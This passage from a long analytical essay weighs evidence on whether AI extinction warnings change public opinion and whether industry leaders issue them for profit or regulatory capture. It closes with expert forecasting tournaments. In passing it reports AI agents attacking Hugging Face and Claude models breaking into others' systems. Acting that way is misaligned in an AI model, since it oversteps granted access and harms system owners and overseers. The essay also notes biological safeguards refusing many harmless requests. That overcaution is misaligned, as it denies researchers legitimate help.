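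Respondents also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and rated present harms as more likely, whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi summed this up in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* by saying that people worry much more about present risks. The impact ratings complicate his summary, because respondents scored existential risks about the same as present harms, although the end of humanity would be worse than biased software by any ordinary standard. Perhaps a ten-point scale can't capture the difference. Either way, these ratings are a poor guide to how people weigh a remote disaster against lesser harms that are common.

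The experiments also settle only part of the critics' complaint. A respondent can rate one danger higher without rating another lower, but legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited money. Extinction warnings could take up both without changing what ordinary readers think about bias. In the same release, Hoes was careful to claim only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

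### Longer texts, with fear and with hope

Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, tested whole articles rather than headlines. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One gave only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

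The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers rated existential risk from AI as extremely high, the top rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. These differences at the extremes are larger than Hoes and Gilardi's averages would suggest.

Readers found the frightening article less credible. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most, though the differences among the three could be due to chance. Roniger thinks readers of the hopeful article were more willing to believe that regulation would work. The frightening article won the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

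Some of these findings are less certain than the main result. Roniger attributed the rise in perceived risk mainly to fear, because readers who felt more afraid also gave higher ratings. But she randomized only which article people read, and those who already thought AI dangerous may have been easier to frighten. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out to her that the three articles may also have differed in ways unrelated to emotion. Roniger herself warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

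A more recent study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), included an even heavier dose of warnings. It mainly tested whether humanlike descriptions of AI change opinions, and found little sign that they do. To check that reading could change opinions at all in one sitting, the researchers also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet and analysed responses from the 97 who passed a comprehension test. The packet contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risk, one of which said AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

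These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, meaning how many times better the data fit a real change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the belief closest to the September 2026 warnings. The data favoured no change in beliefs about whether AI would replace human workers.

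The factor of 147,000 rules out chance as the explanation, but nothing else. The researchers compared the Doomsday readers' answers before and after reading, not with the answers of people who read neutral packets, so this part of the study lacks the protection of random assignment. People who have just been paid to read three alarming articles can also guess what answer the researchers want. The result on safety testing is weaker still, because the questions before and after reading were different and the second set may have prompted gloomier answers. The result on society is more trustworthy because the question was the same both times.

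### Extinction against jobs and children

A message that worries people may not move them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The two lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI's risks. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and chose the most and least compelling. On average, they saw each message about three times, alongside varying sets of other messages.

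Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should talk about everyday harms to build demand for rules that would also reduce the extreme risks.

Their data support a narrower conclusion. Forced choices rank the 18 messages against each other but don't show whether any of them persuades, so even the lowest-ranked message could change opinions. Three messages are also a small sample of what one might say about extinction, and a single unpopular message can lower a theme's average. When a message about an AI therapist was excluded, the mental health theme's average rose to zero, the point at which people pick a message as best and worst about equally often. Extinction's low score may also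 partly reflect which messages were chosen.

The researchers also suggested psychological reasons why extinction did poorly. One is that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. Roniger's experiment gives some evidence against this, because readers of her frightening article said they were more likely than the control group to look for information about AI risk and to talk about it. The effects were small, and people often do not do what they say they will do in the next six months. Another suggested reason is that people engage more readily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. This fits the poll in which most voters who expected extinction still left AI off their list of top issues. Hoes and Gilardi measured belief, while the Seismic test measured what people would rather act on, so both results can be right.

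### Newcomers and people who already have a view

AI experts have proved harder to persuade than the general public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience and randomly assigned each to one of four readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an essay by the technologist Bill Joy; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article that mentioned neither extinction nor AI that outperforms scientists. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

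Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and no reading was clearly more persuasive than the others. Field suggested that experts hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them. Some of the written comments do seem to come from people who had heard the arguments before, including one that complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, which is far too few to detect an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

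An audience at Harvard showed a similar pattern. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk there. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a moderated conversation, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the matched answers of 89 people who took the same survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, rose from 50% to 70%.

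This makes the shift look larger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range (40–60%) to the middle of the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their estimates apply to a world without much regulation.

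| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' views changed most, as one would expect if people who know the arguments have already taken them into account. The experts' fall comes from only two people, too few to support a conclusion. If the pattern holds more widely, warnings should have less effect as more people become familiar with the argument, and one that reaches a new audience should have more effect than its content alone would suggest. Coxon's posts probably reached many people who had never read about alignment.

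The Harvard figures can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. People who attend an evening talk about a book with that title are not typical, and this audience began with a median estimate of 50%. The study had no control group that heard a different talk. About 180 people attended, and 40 of the 129 who answered the first survey aren't in the matched results. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average shift is too high. Kestin and Soares were measuring the effect of a talk that one of them gave, and they acknowledged that the audience may have felt some pressure to report higher numbers afterward, even anonymously.

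### The messenger

Soares is a campaigner, and the talk might have had a different effect if Sam Altman had given it. The theory of elite cues predicts that the same words will persuade listeners more when they come from someone on their side, and less, or not at all, when they come from someone they distrust. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies.

*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes an experiment that can separate the effect of what a message about AI says from the effect of who delivers it. In a representative American survey, Mitts and Raviv randomly varied both and then measured support for regulation. The abstract doesn't give results. The messages concerned racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, so even a clear result would not show whose warnings about extinction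 people believe.

A later experiment with the same kind of design did report results. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no text or one of four texts, which gave good or bad news about AI's effect on the environment and came from either a scientist or a journalist. Respondents then rated that effect from −100 to 100. Good news raised the rating by about 21 points, and bad news lowered it by about 29 (28 from a scientist, 30 from a journalist). The messenger clearly affected only one of many outcomes, the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge, and with that many outcomes, chance alone would produce about one such result.

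In this experiment, the message had an effect, but who delivered it made little difference. However, the messengers were not very different, since the journalist was reporting what scientists had found and neither had a financial stake. The subject is also less partisan than a call to regulate an industry. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people would treat a warning from Dario Amodei like one from a professor.

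Brodeur and colleagues also found that bad news about AI's energy use made people about 10 points more pessimistic, on the same 200-point scale, about AI's overall effect on humanity. Worry can evidently spread from one AI problem to another, which could help explain why concern about extinction rose in early 2025 alongside other worries about AI.

Other evidence on messengers is thinner. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a study of Americans and Dutch people, respondents said they trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels, but the sources people say they trust don't always change their minds. YouGov's 2023 wording test is the closest thing to a randomised trial of industry leaders as messengers, and citing them made no clear difference to support for a pause.

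### Executives' warnings and a real incident

The most direct evidence on executives comes from focus groups held to find a persuasive case for AI safety rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they respond to each passage.

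The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Both liberals and conservatives now took catastrophic risk more seriously, and some compared the story with *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

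In polls since 2023, liberals have become more worried about extinction and conservatives have not, as one would expect if executives' warnings persuade only liberals. The result fits less neatly with the theory that people take cues from elites on their own side. Musk worked in Donald Trump's administration in 2025, so conservatives might have been expected to listen to him. But the script named all three men together, so we can't tell how conservatives would have responded to Musk alone.

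The comparison between the rounds is weak evidence that the incident persuaded people. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made people less likely to object. It replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Engagious did not report how many people took part or assign them to scripts at random, so the August groups may simply have been easier to persuade. Even if the change of script made the difference, it removed the executives at the same time as it added the incident, so conservatives may have liked the new script better because three men they distrusted were no longer in it.

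Still, the finding is plausible. To believe an executive's warning, listeners have to trust his judgement about the future, whereas an incident has already happened. The finding also fits Jain's view that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, although Engagious' participants had seen nothing themselves and hearing a story was apparently enough.

An experiment on a different question also suggests that people can change their minds about AI without experiencing its effects at first hand. Margalit and Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to a human or an AI boss and followed them through three rounds of surveys. Working for the AI boss changed how well they did the job but not what they thought about the use of AI in public decisions. Information about the technology did change their attitudes, even when it conflicted with their own experience.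 If fear of extinction works the same way, people could learn it from the news even if AI has never harmed them.

The July groups also supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for regulation may therefore depend less on fear of extinction than campaigners on either side assume.

### What nobody has tested

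The experiments above that measured a warning's effect did so within minutes, or by the end of the evening at the latest, so nobody knows how much of the effect would have remained a month later. Some of it may fade, since polls found that concern about extinction fell between 2023 and late 2024 while the warnings continued. But people may also have become less worried for other reasons, such as a year and a half of using chatbots without disaster. Asking the same participants again after four weeks would help show whether the effect lasts.

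Repetition could work in the opposite direction. Hou and colleagues noted that effects too small for them to detect might add up over months of exposure. In real life, people also choose what to read, hear Jensen Huang's rebuttal as well as Hubinger's warning, and discuss both with friends. An experiment that pays people to read only one side, without discussion, might overstate the effect of a single article and understate the effect of a month of repeated coverage like September 2026.

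There also seems to be no published experiment that randomly attributes the same extinction warning to an AI executive or to an independent scientist, though this would be the most direct test of whether leaders' authority creates worry. Roniger listed the choice of communicator among the questions still to explore. Such a trial would need many people, because the difference between messengers may well be small. Suppose it were 0.1 points on a five-point scale, about a third of the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, similar to those in Field's survey, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require:

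people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.1² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,900

A trial comparing the same warning attributed to an executive, to a scientist and to no one would therefore need about 5,700 people, just over half the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

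## The public record of what industry leaders said and stood to gain

A trial comparing messengers could show whether executives' warnings persuade people, but not why executives give them, which is what their critics care about most. However, someone who gives warnings for money should tend to give them when money is short, to people who have some, and to stop when the warnings no longer bring it in. AI leaders have talked about extinction in public for more than a decade, so anyone can compare their statements with their interests and conduct.

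### Four alleged motives

Andrew Ng gave three of the motives in his New Delhi speech. According to NDTV Profit, he said that talk of the end of the world was "great PR" and helped convince investors that a company's technology was powerful. The third motive was regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the regulated firms. A company that has spent billions of dollars training a model loses business if someone else gives away a comparable one. Ng argued that such companies stoke fear to persuade governments to block free models.

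Another critic, the writer Richard Seymour, argues that groundless threats divert opposition and regulation from harms that already exist, such as scams, pressure on wages, and the water and power that data centres use. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises his case in Italian. His original essay, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Someone who warns that a chatbot's successor will end civilisation accepts and repeats its maker's claim that the technology is immensely powerful.

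The charge is hardest to answer when it accuses nobody of lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they wrote. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, allows that the risks may be real and calls the warnings part of the sell, "intentional or not". A reader who thinks AI could wipe out civilisation will readily believe that it can handle everyday tasks such as answering email. Seymour adds that the danger gives the companies a reason to exist, because conscientious people must build AI before reckless ones do. People who think AI is too dangerous for anyone to build don't found AI companies, so the founders who fear it are those who think they should build it first, and they raise money on the strength of that belief. An industry could therefore end up with leaders who sincerely hold fears that are also profitable.

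Each motive should leave different traces.

| Alleged motive | How a warning would pay | What to expect if the motive is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Customers conclude that the product is powerful. | Companies use the danger to sell to customers. |
| Investment | Investors conclude the same. | Warnings grow when a company needs capital and fade when it doesn't. |
| Regulatory capture | Governments impose rules that rivals can't meet. | Companies support strict rules, above all on free models. |
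| Distraction | Voters and legislators neglect present harms. | Leaders who warn of extinction avoid talking about present harms. |

### Warnings that came before the companies

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that all these stories are "clearly false". Much of his evidence is about dates. On 27 October 2013, Dario Amodei took part in a long written debate about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky (later Nate Soares's co-author) and others. Amodei had no job in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and later agreed to give $10 million to AI safety research. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

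Amodei's record is the most useful of the three because he proposed much the same remedy long before he had shares to sell. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Amodei's plan of September 2026 also moves from agreement among companies to agreement among states.

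Hedley's account also suggests that in 2017 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saw no commercial value in frightening people about AI, though he was the executive keenest on raising money. When Hedley explained how to avoid a catastrophic race, Brockman "kept going back to" how to raise more money and win.

Altman's early statements are weaker evidence. He made them only ten months before founding OpenAI, and Seymour points out that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding it. In the same 2015 post, Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which would benefit his own company if it counted as one of the good guys. None of this shows that he was insincere, but his post was closer to a business interest than Amodei's 2013 debate was.

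Concern about AI extinction is older than any of these companies. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* (worldspiritsockpuppet), Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, describes spending time with a community of worried people around San Francisco in 2012. The Irish writer Mark O'Connell recalls in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) that he met similar people while researching a book published in 2017. He thought they were wrong, so he has no reason to exaggerate how long they have been saying it. The researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators that the claim that the warnings are a corporate stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product (openparliament.ca).

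### People without a stake, and people who gave one up

Alexander's other main argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a survey of academic researchers and two Turing Award winners who turned to campaigning in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but he also says Hinton left a job at Google to give his warning, so Bengio is the better example of an outsider. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and has the largest current stake in the industry of the three, and he says he isn't worried.

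Some people gave up money or put it at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by leaving Anthropic, according to Alexander. A publicity campaign wouldn't normally ask its spokesmen to give up their pay. Alexander also claims that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people outside or people who have left, but a list of names can't show that without a count of how many people in each group kept quiet.

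Signatures from independent experts are also weaker evidence of a fear of extinction than they look. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) contacted early signatories of the March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Most contributors didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and almost none had much hope of a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. The contributors signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and many were thinking of misinformation, lost jobs or concentrated power.

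There were too few replies to tell how typical these signatories were. Still, the replies show that people with no commercial stake can sign an alarming text for tactical reasons. Critics are right that signatories don't always mean every word, but commercial interest isn't the only explanation.

This evidence disproves the claim that executives invented the danger to sell their products. It can't disprove the more careful claim that they believed in the danger early and later found it useful. Alexander's evidence also doesn't address Serazio's version, in which a completely sincere belief can still help sell products. To test those claims, we have to look at what the leaders did once they had companies.

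### Selling to customers and to investors

If warnings of extinction helped sell chatbots, companies would presumably use them in their advertisements. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In the commercials he describes, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. This weakens the case that industry leaders warn of extinction for publicity, at least when the audience is consumers. Companies can also advertise a model's power without frightening anyone, as in Seymour's own example of hype, OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

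The warnings may even have put customers off. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Several AI chief executives privately told Axios they feared a movement to ban AI by 2028. In a Capital Brief article, the founders seem baffled that people believed them. Alexander argues that a plot like this would be incredibly dumb, but companies do adopt bad strategies, so the warnings could have been a deliberate campaign even if they backfired.

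Axios points out that warnings could also appeal to investors, because if AI is both powerful and dangerous, it may seem that only a few companies can build it safely. Amodei's own case for Anthropic is that a careful company should get to the most powerful systems first. In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. That is consistent with the claim that warnings attract investors, but they might have invested the same amount in a company with equally good models and a chief executive who was more optimistic about AI.

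The best evidence against the investment motive comes from companies whose leaders never warned of extinction. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in December 2024 by the journalist Garrison Lovely, collected statements from the heads of the largest technology firms. At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Musk was the only current leader of a big technology firm who had said explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called them "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's market value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in about two years, so investors evidently didn't need extinction warnings to buy AI shares.

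This comparison isn't quite fair to the critics. Nvidia and Amazon already had profits to show investors, while a young laboratory that loses money has to persuade them with a story about the future. The investment motive would therefore be strongest at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders did warn. Lovely found that these leaders softened their tone as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and his September 2024 essay on the age of intelligence didn't mention extinction. A month later Amodei published a long essay on how well AI could go.

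This softening has at least three possible explanations. Altman may have dropped a story he no longer needed. Lovely thinks new pressures, above all fear of regulation, made leaders more careful about what they said in public. Or the leaders may have changed their minds as the models improved. The first explanation supports the charge, while the second implies that extinction talk had become bad for business.

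The return of the warnings in 2026 is just as ambiguous. As the critics would predict, it came while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, but it also came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A call to slow down seems unlikely to appeal to investors who want growth. But a slowdown that bound every company would protect those already ahead, so even Amodei's proposal doesn't clearly go against Anthropic's interests.

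Private statements would help show whether the concern is sincere, since nobody needs to market to colleagues. An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely about discussing the question privately with "basically everyone relevant" and said it was usually "quite a genuine concern". This is the account of one anonymous person with an interest in the answer, but it fits the earlier record better than a cynical explanation does.

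### Incidents as advertising

The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx extends the charge from warnings to accidents, saying in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of "rogue" agents "escaping" generate press and impress potential investors. Ng suspects that businesses also tell these stories to avoid blame. In Ng's comparison, nobody blames the hammer when a person dents a wall with it, but a business can avoid blame by saying that its AI went rogue.

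Anthropic could have done this after Claude models broke into other people's systems, but at first it played the incidents down. It told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and weren't evidence that the models had misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter. A company that wanted to look as if it had built something terrifying would hardly have begun by blaming a faulty set-up. Anthropic's first response looks more like ordinary damage control, which is also self-interested but, unlike criti-hype, makes the models seem less dangerous.

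### Bills: SB 1047 to the leaked draft

Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although Ng's version of regulatory capture implies that they should welcome strict rules. Lovely calls the bill the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Zuckerberg had seen the connection between fear and regulation by 2014. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he asked Musk that year to tone down his warnings because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

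Companies' positions on state laws have since diverged. Anthropic supported SB 53, a later California law, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315, in May 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noted in *AI #168*. What the companies asked legislators to add to the bills or remove from them is more useful evidence of their motives than whether they supported or opposed them. If critics treat opposition to SB 1047 as greed and support for the later bills as regulatory capture, no lobbying record could contradict their theory.

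In October 2026, a draft leaked of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order it.

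Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosures, third-party audits and the reporting of critical incidents. In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the bill contradicts that statement. It does so only if the new federal law would be weak, which is what the company's critics say.

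In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft arguably makes it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. The word "imminent" is the hardest part of the draft to reconcile with the company's warnings. The swarm attack that Amodei feared in September would do far more than $1 billion of damage, but officials would struggle to prove to a judge, before a model's release, that it was imminent.

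Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI defended the bill, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had proposed, though weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House. He praised its rules on auditors' continuing employment and access to information. He also suggested that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic has grounds for that distrust, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. An earlier bipartisan draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would also have overridden state laws, for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

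Anthropic has since said it will revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates objected most loudly. If the extinction warnings and the lobbying were parts of one plan, the company had alarmed the people most likely to hold it to what it had said.

The draft supports a broad charge of capture but weakens Ng's narrower one. Anthropic did try to shape the law in ways that suited it, but none of the terms above would ban free models or set a standard that only a rich company could meet. They would limit what the government could do to the leading laboratories, as an ordinary firm that disliked regulation might want. Fear could still help Anthropic, because a frightened public makes Congress more likely to pass something, and a company with a draft ready can influence what Congress passes. Mowshowitz suspects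 that Anthropic wanted to override state laws before the current Congress ended. This version of the capture charge has the best evidence, and it could be true even if the warnings are also true.

Political spending would be another good test if we knew what the money was for. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* accuses major AI companies of "massive lobbying spending" and of setting up phony coalitions, but gives no totals. It says the companies are now trying to win over a public they had spent years alarming. If so, they are paying to undo the effect of their warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings were good publicity.

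### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

After the leak, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed actions by Anthropic that didn't seem to match its statements. The company had made deals for $500 billion of computing power and was designing its own chips. It was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, which Amodei had given as a reason to slow down. It had also dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough.

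In his reply, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* on thezvi, Amodei listed things Anthropic had done to its own disadvantage. It had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, which he thinks used up much of a lead of several months. Its biological safeguards block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise looser ones. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. He called the chips and computing deals ordinary business, defended the change of policy as necessary flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the letter to Congress and the draft bill better.

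These costs are Anthropic's own claims, and some of the decisions behind them also benefited the company. Withholding a model because it is too dangerous to release is also memorable advertising for it. Supporting limits on chip exports annoys suppliers but also hurts Chinese rivals. The loss of biology customers is harder to explain as self-interest, because a reputation for refusing legitimate questions does not make a company look good. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

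Calvin's list is better evidence of a different fault, which is that leaders can believe a technology is dangerous, give up some revenue because of it, and still keep building because they think someone worse would otherwise build it first. That second belief is very convenient for a company, and outsiders can't easily check it. This is a good reason to have somebody else decide when the leaders should stop, though it doesn't show that they are pretending to be afraid.

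### Present harms

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that AI is already doing damage in fields such as war and health care, where inflated claims about its abilities have encouraged people to use it too soon. Industry leaders also talk publicly about harms other than extinction. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate huge numbers of white-collar jobs, and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir has predicted severe disruption to society. If leaders talked about extinction to hide the harms Marcetic describes, they should have avoided these warnings, which give voters a more immediate reason to object to AI than extinction does.

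Experiments found little sign that extinction headlines make readers care less about present harms. But in a legislature, a focus on catastrophe could displace action on those harms, even if nobody intended it. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would let the government block a model over only three kinds of catastrophe. Congress rarely passes several laws on the same subject in quick succession, so passing a bill aimed only at disasters could keep it from passing one on scams or wages.

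The two concerns can also support each other. Jacobin, which published Seymour and Marcetic, also published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). The article argues that managing AI's risks, from lost jobs to security dangers, will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power, a conclusion that an industry trying to protect its power would not choose.

### Who speaks in the news

Leaders can influence most people only through the news and social media, so their influence depends partly on how much coverage concerns extinction and who is quoted. O'Connell remembers the subject as fringe a decade ago. By September 2026 the New York Times was asking how humans should process the possibility that AI could end humanity, and the Financial Times was explaining why AI's creators feared extinction. Those headlines show that the subject had become respectable, but we can't estimate its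 share of AI coverage from a few memorable headlines, because many stories about AI never mention it.

How much of the alarm appears to come from industry depends on whom a researcher counts. NDTV Profit's report on Ng, for example, names eight people who are worried about AI. Five of them worked at Anthropic or OpenAI at the start of September: Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki. The other three are Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary. Counting all company employees would make the industry look like the main source of the alarm, while counting only chief executives would leave just Amodei. The article also quotes four sceptics, two of whom, Ng and Huang, have businesses in AI.

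A content analysis could measure how often AI stories mentioned extinction and who raised it. Researchers would take a random sample of stories from before and after each warning, and at least two people would code each story independently. They would count executives, other employees, former employees and outside scientists separately, because the September coverage began with a man who had just resigned. If executives were the source in only a small share of the stories about extinction, it would be hard to argue that they directly created the public's worry. A large share would show only that they had the opportunity to do so.

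## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Reporters mostly quote people who want to talk. Surveys and forecasting tournaments also reach experts who have never posted a warning, and their answers can be compared because everyone answers the same questions. A few of these studies also give probabilities for the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics side by side, which the *Statement on AI Risk* did not do.

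### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, according to a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute. Of these, 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. They forecast alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasons. The organisers hoped to combine the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill into one good estimate of each danger, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, but in most categories the two groups never agreed.

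The institute defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median chance of each by 2100. The experts in the first three rows specialize in the danger listed in each row. The institute's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, led with the figures in the bottom row.

| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
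|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

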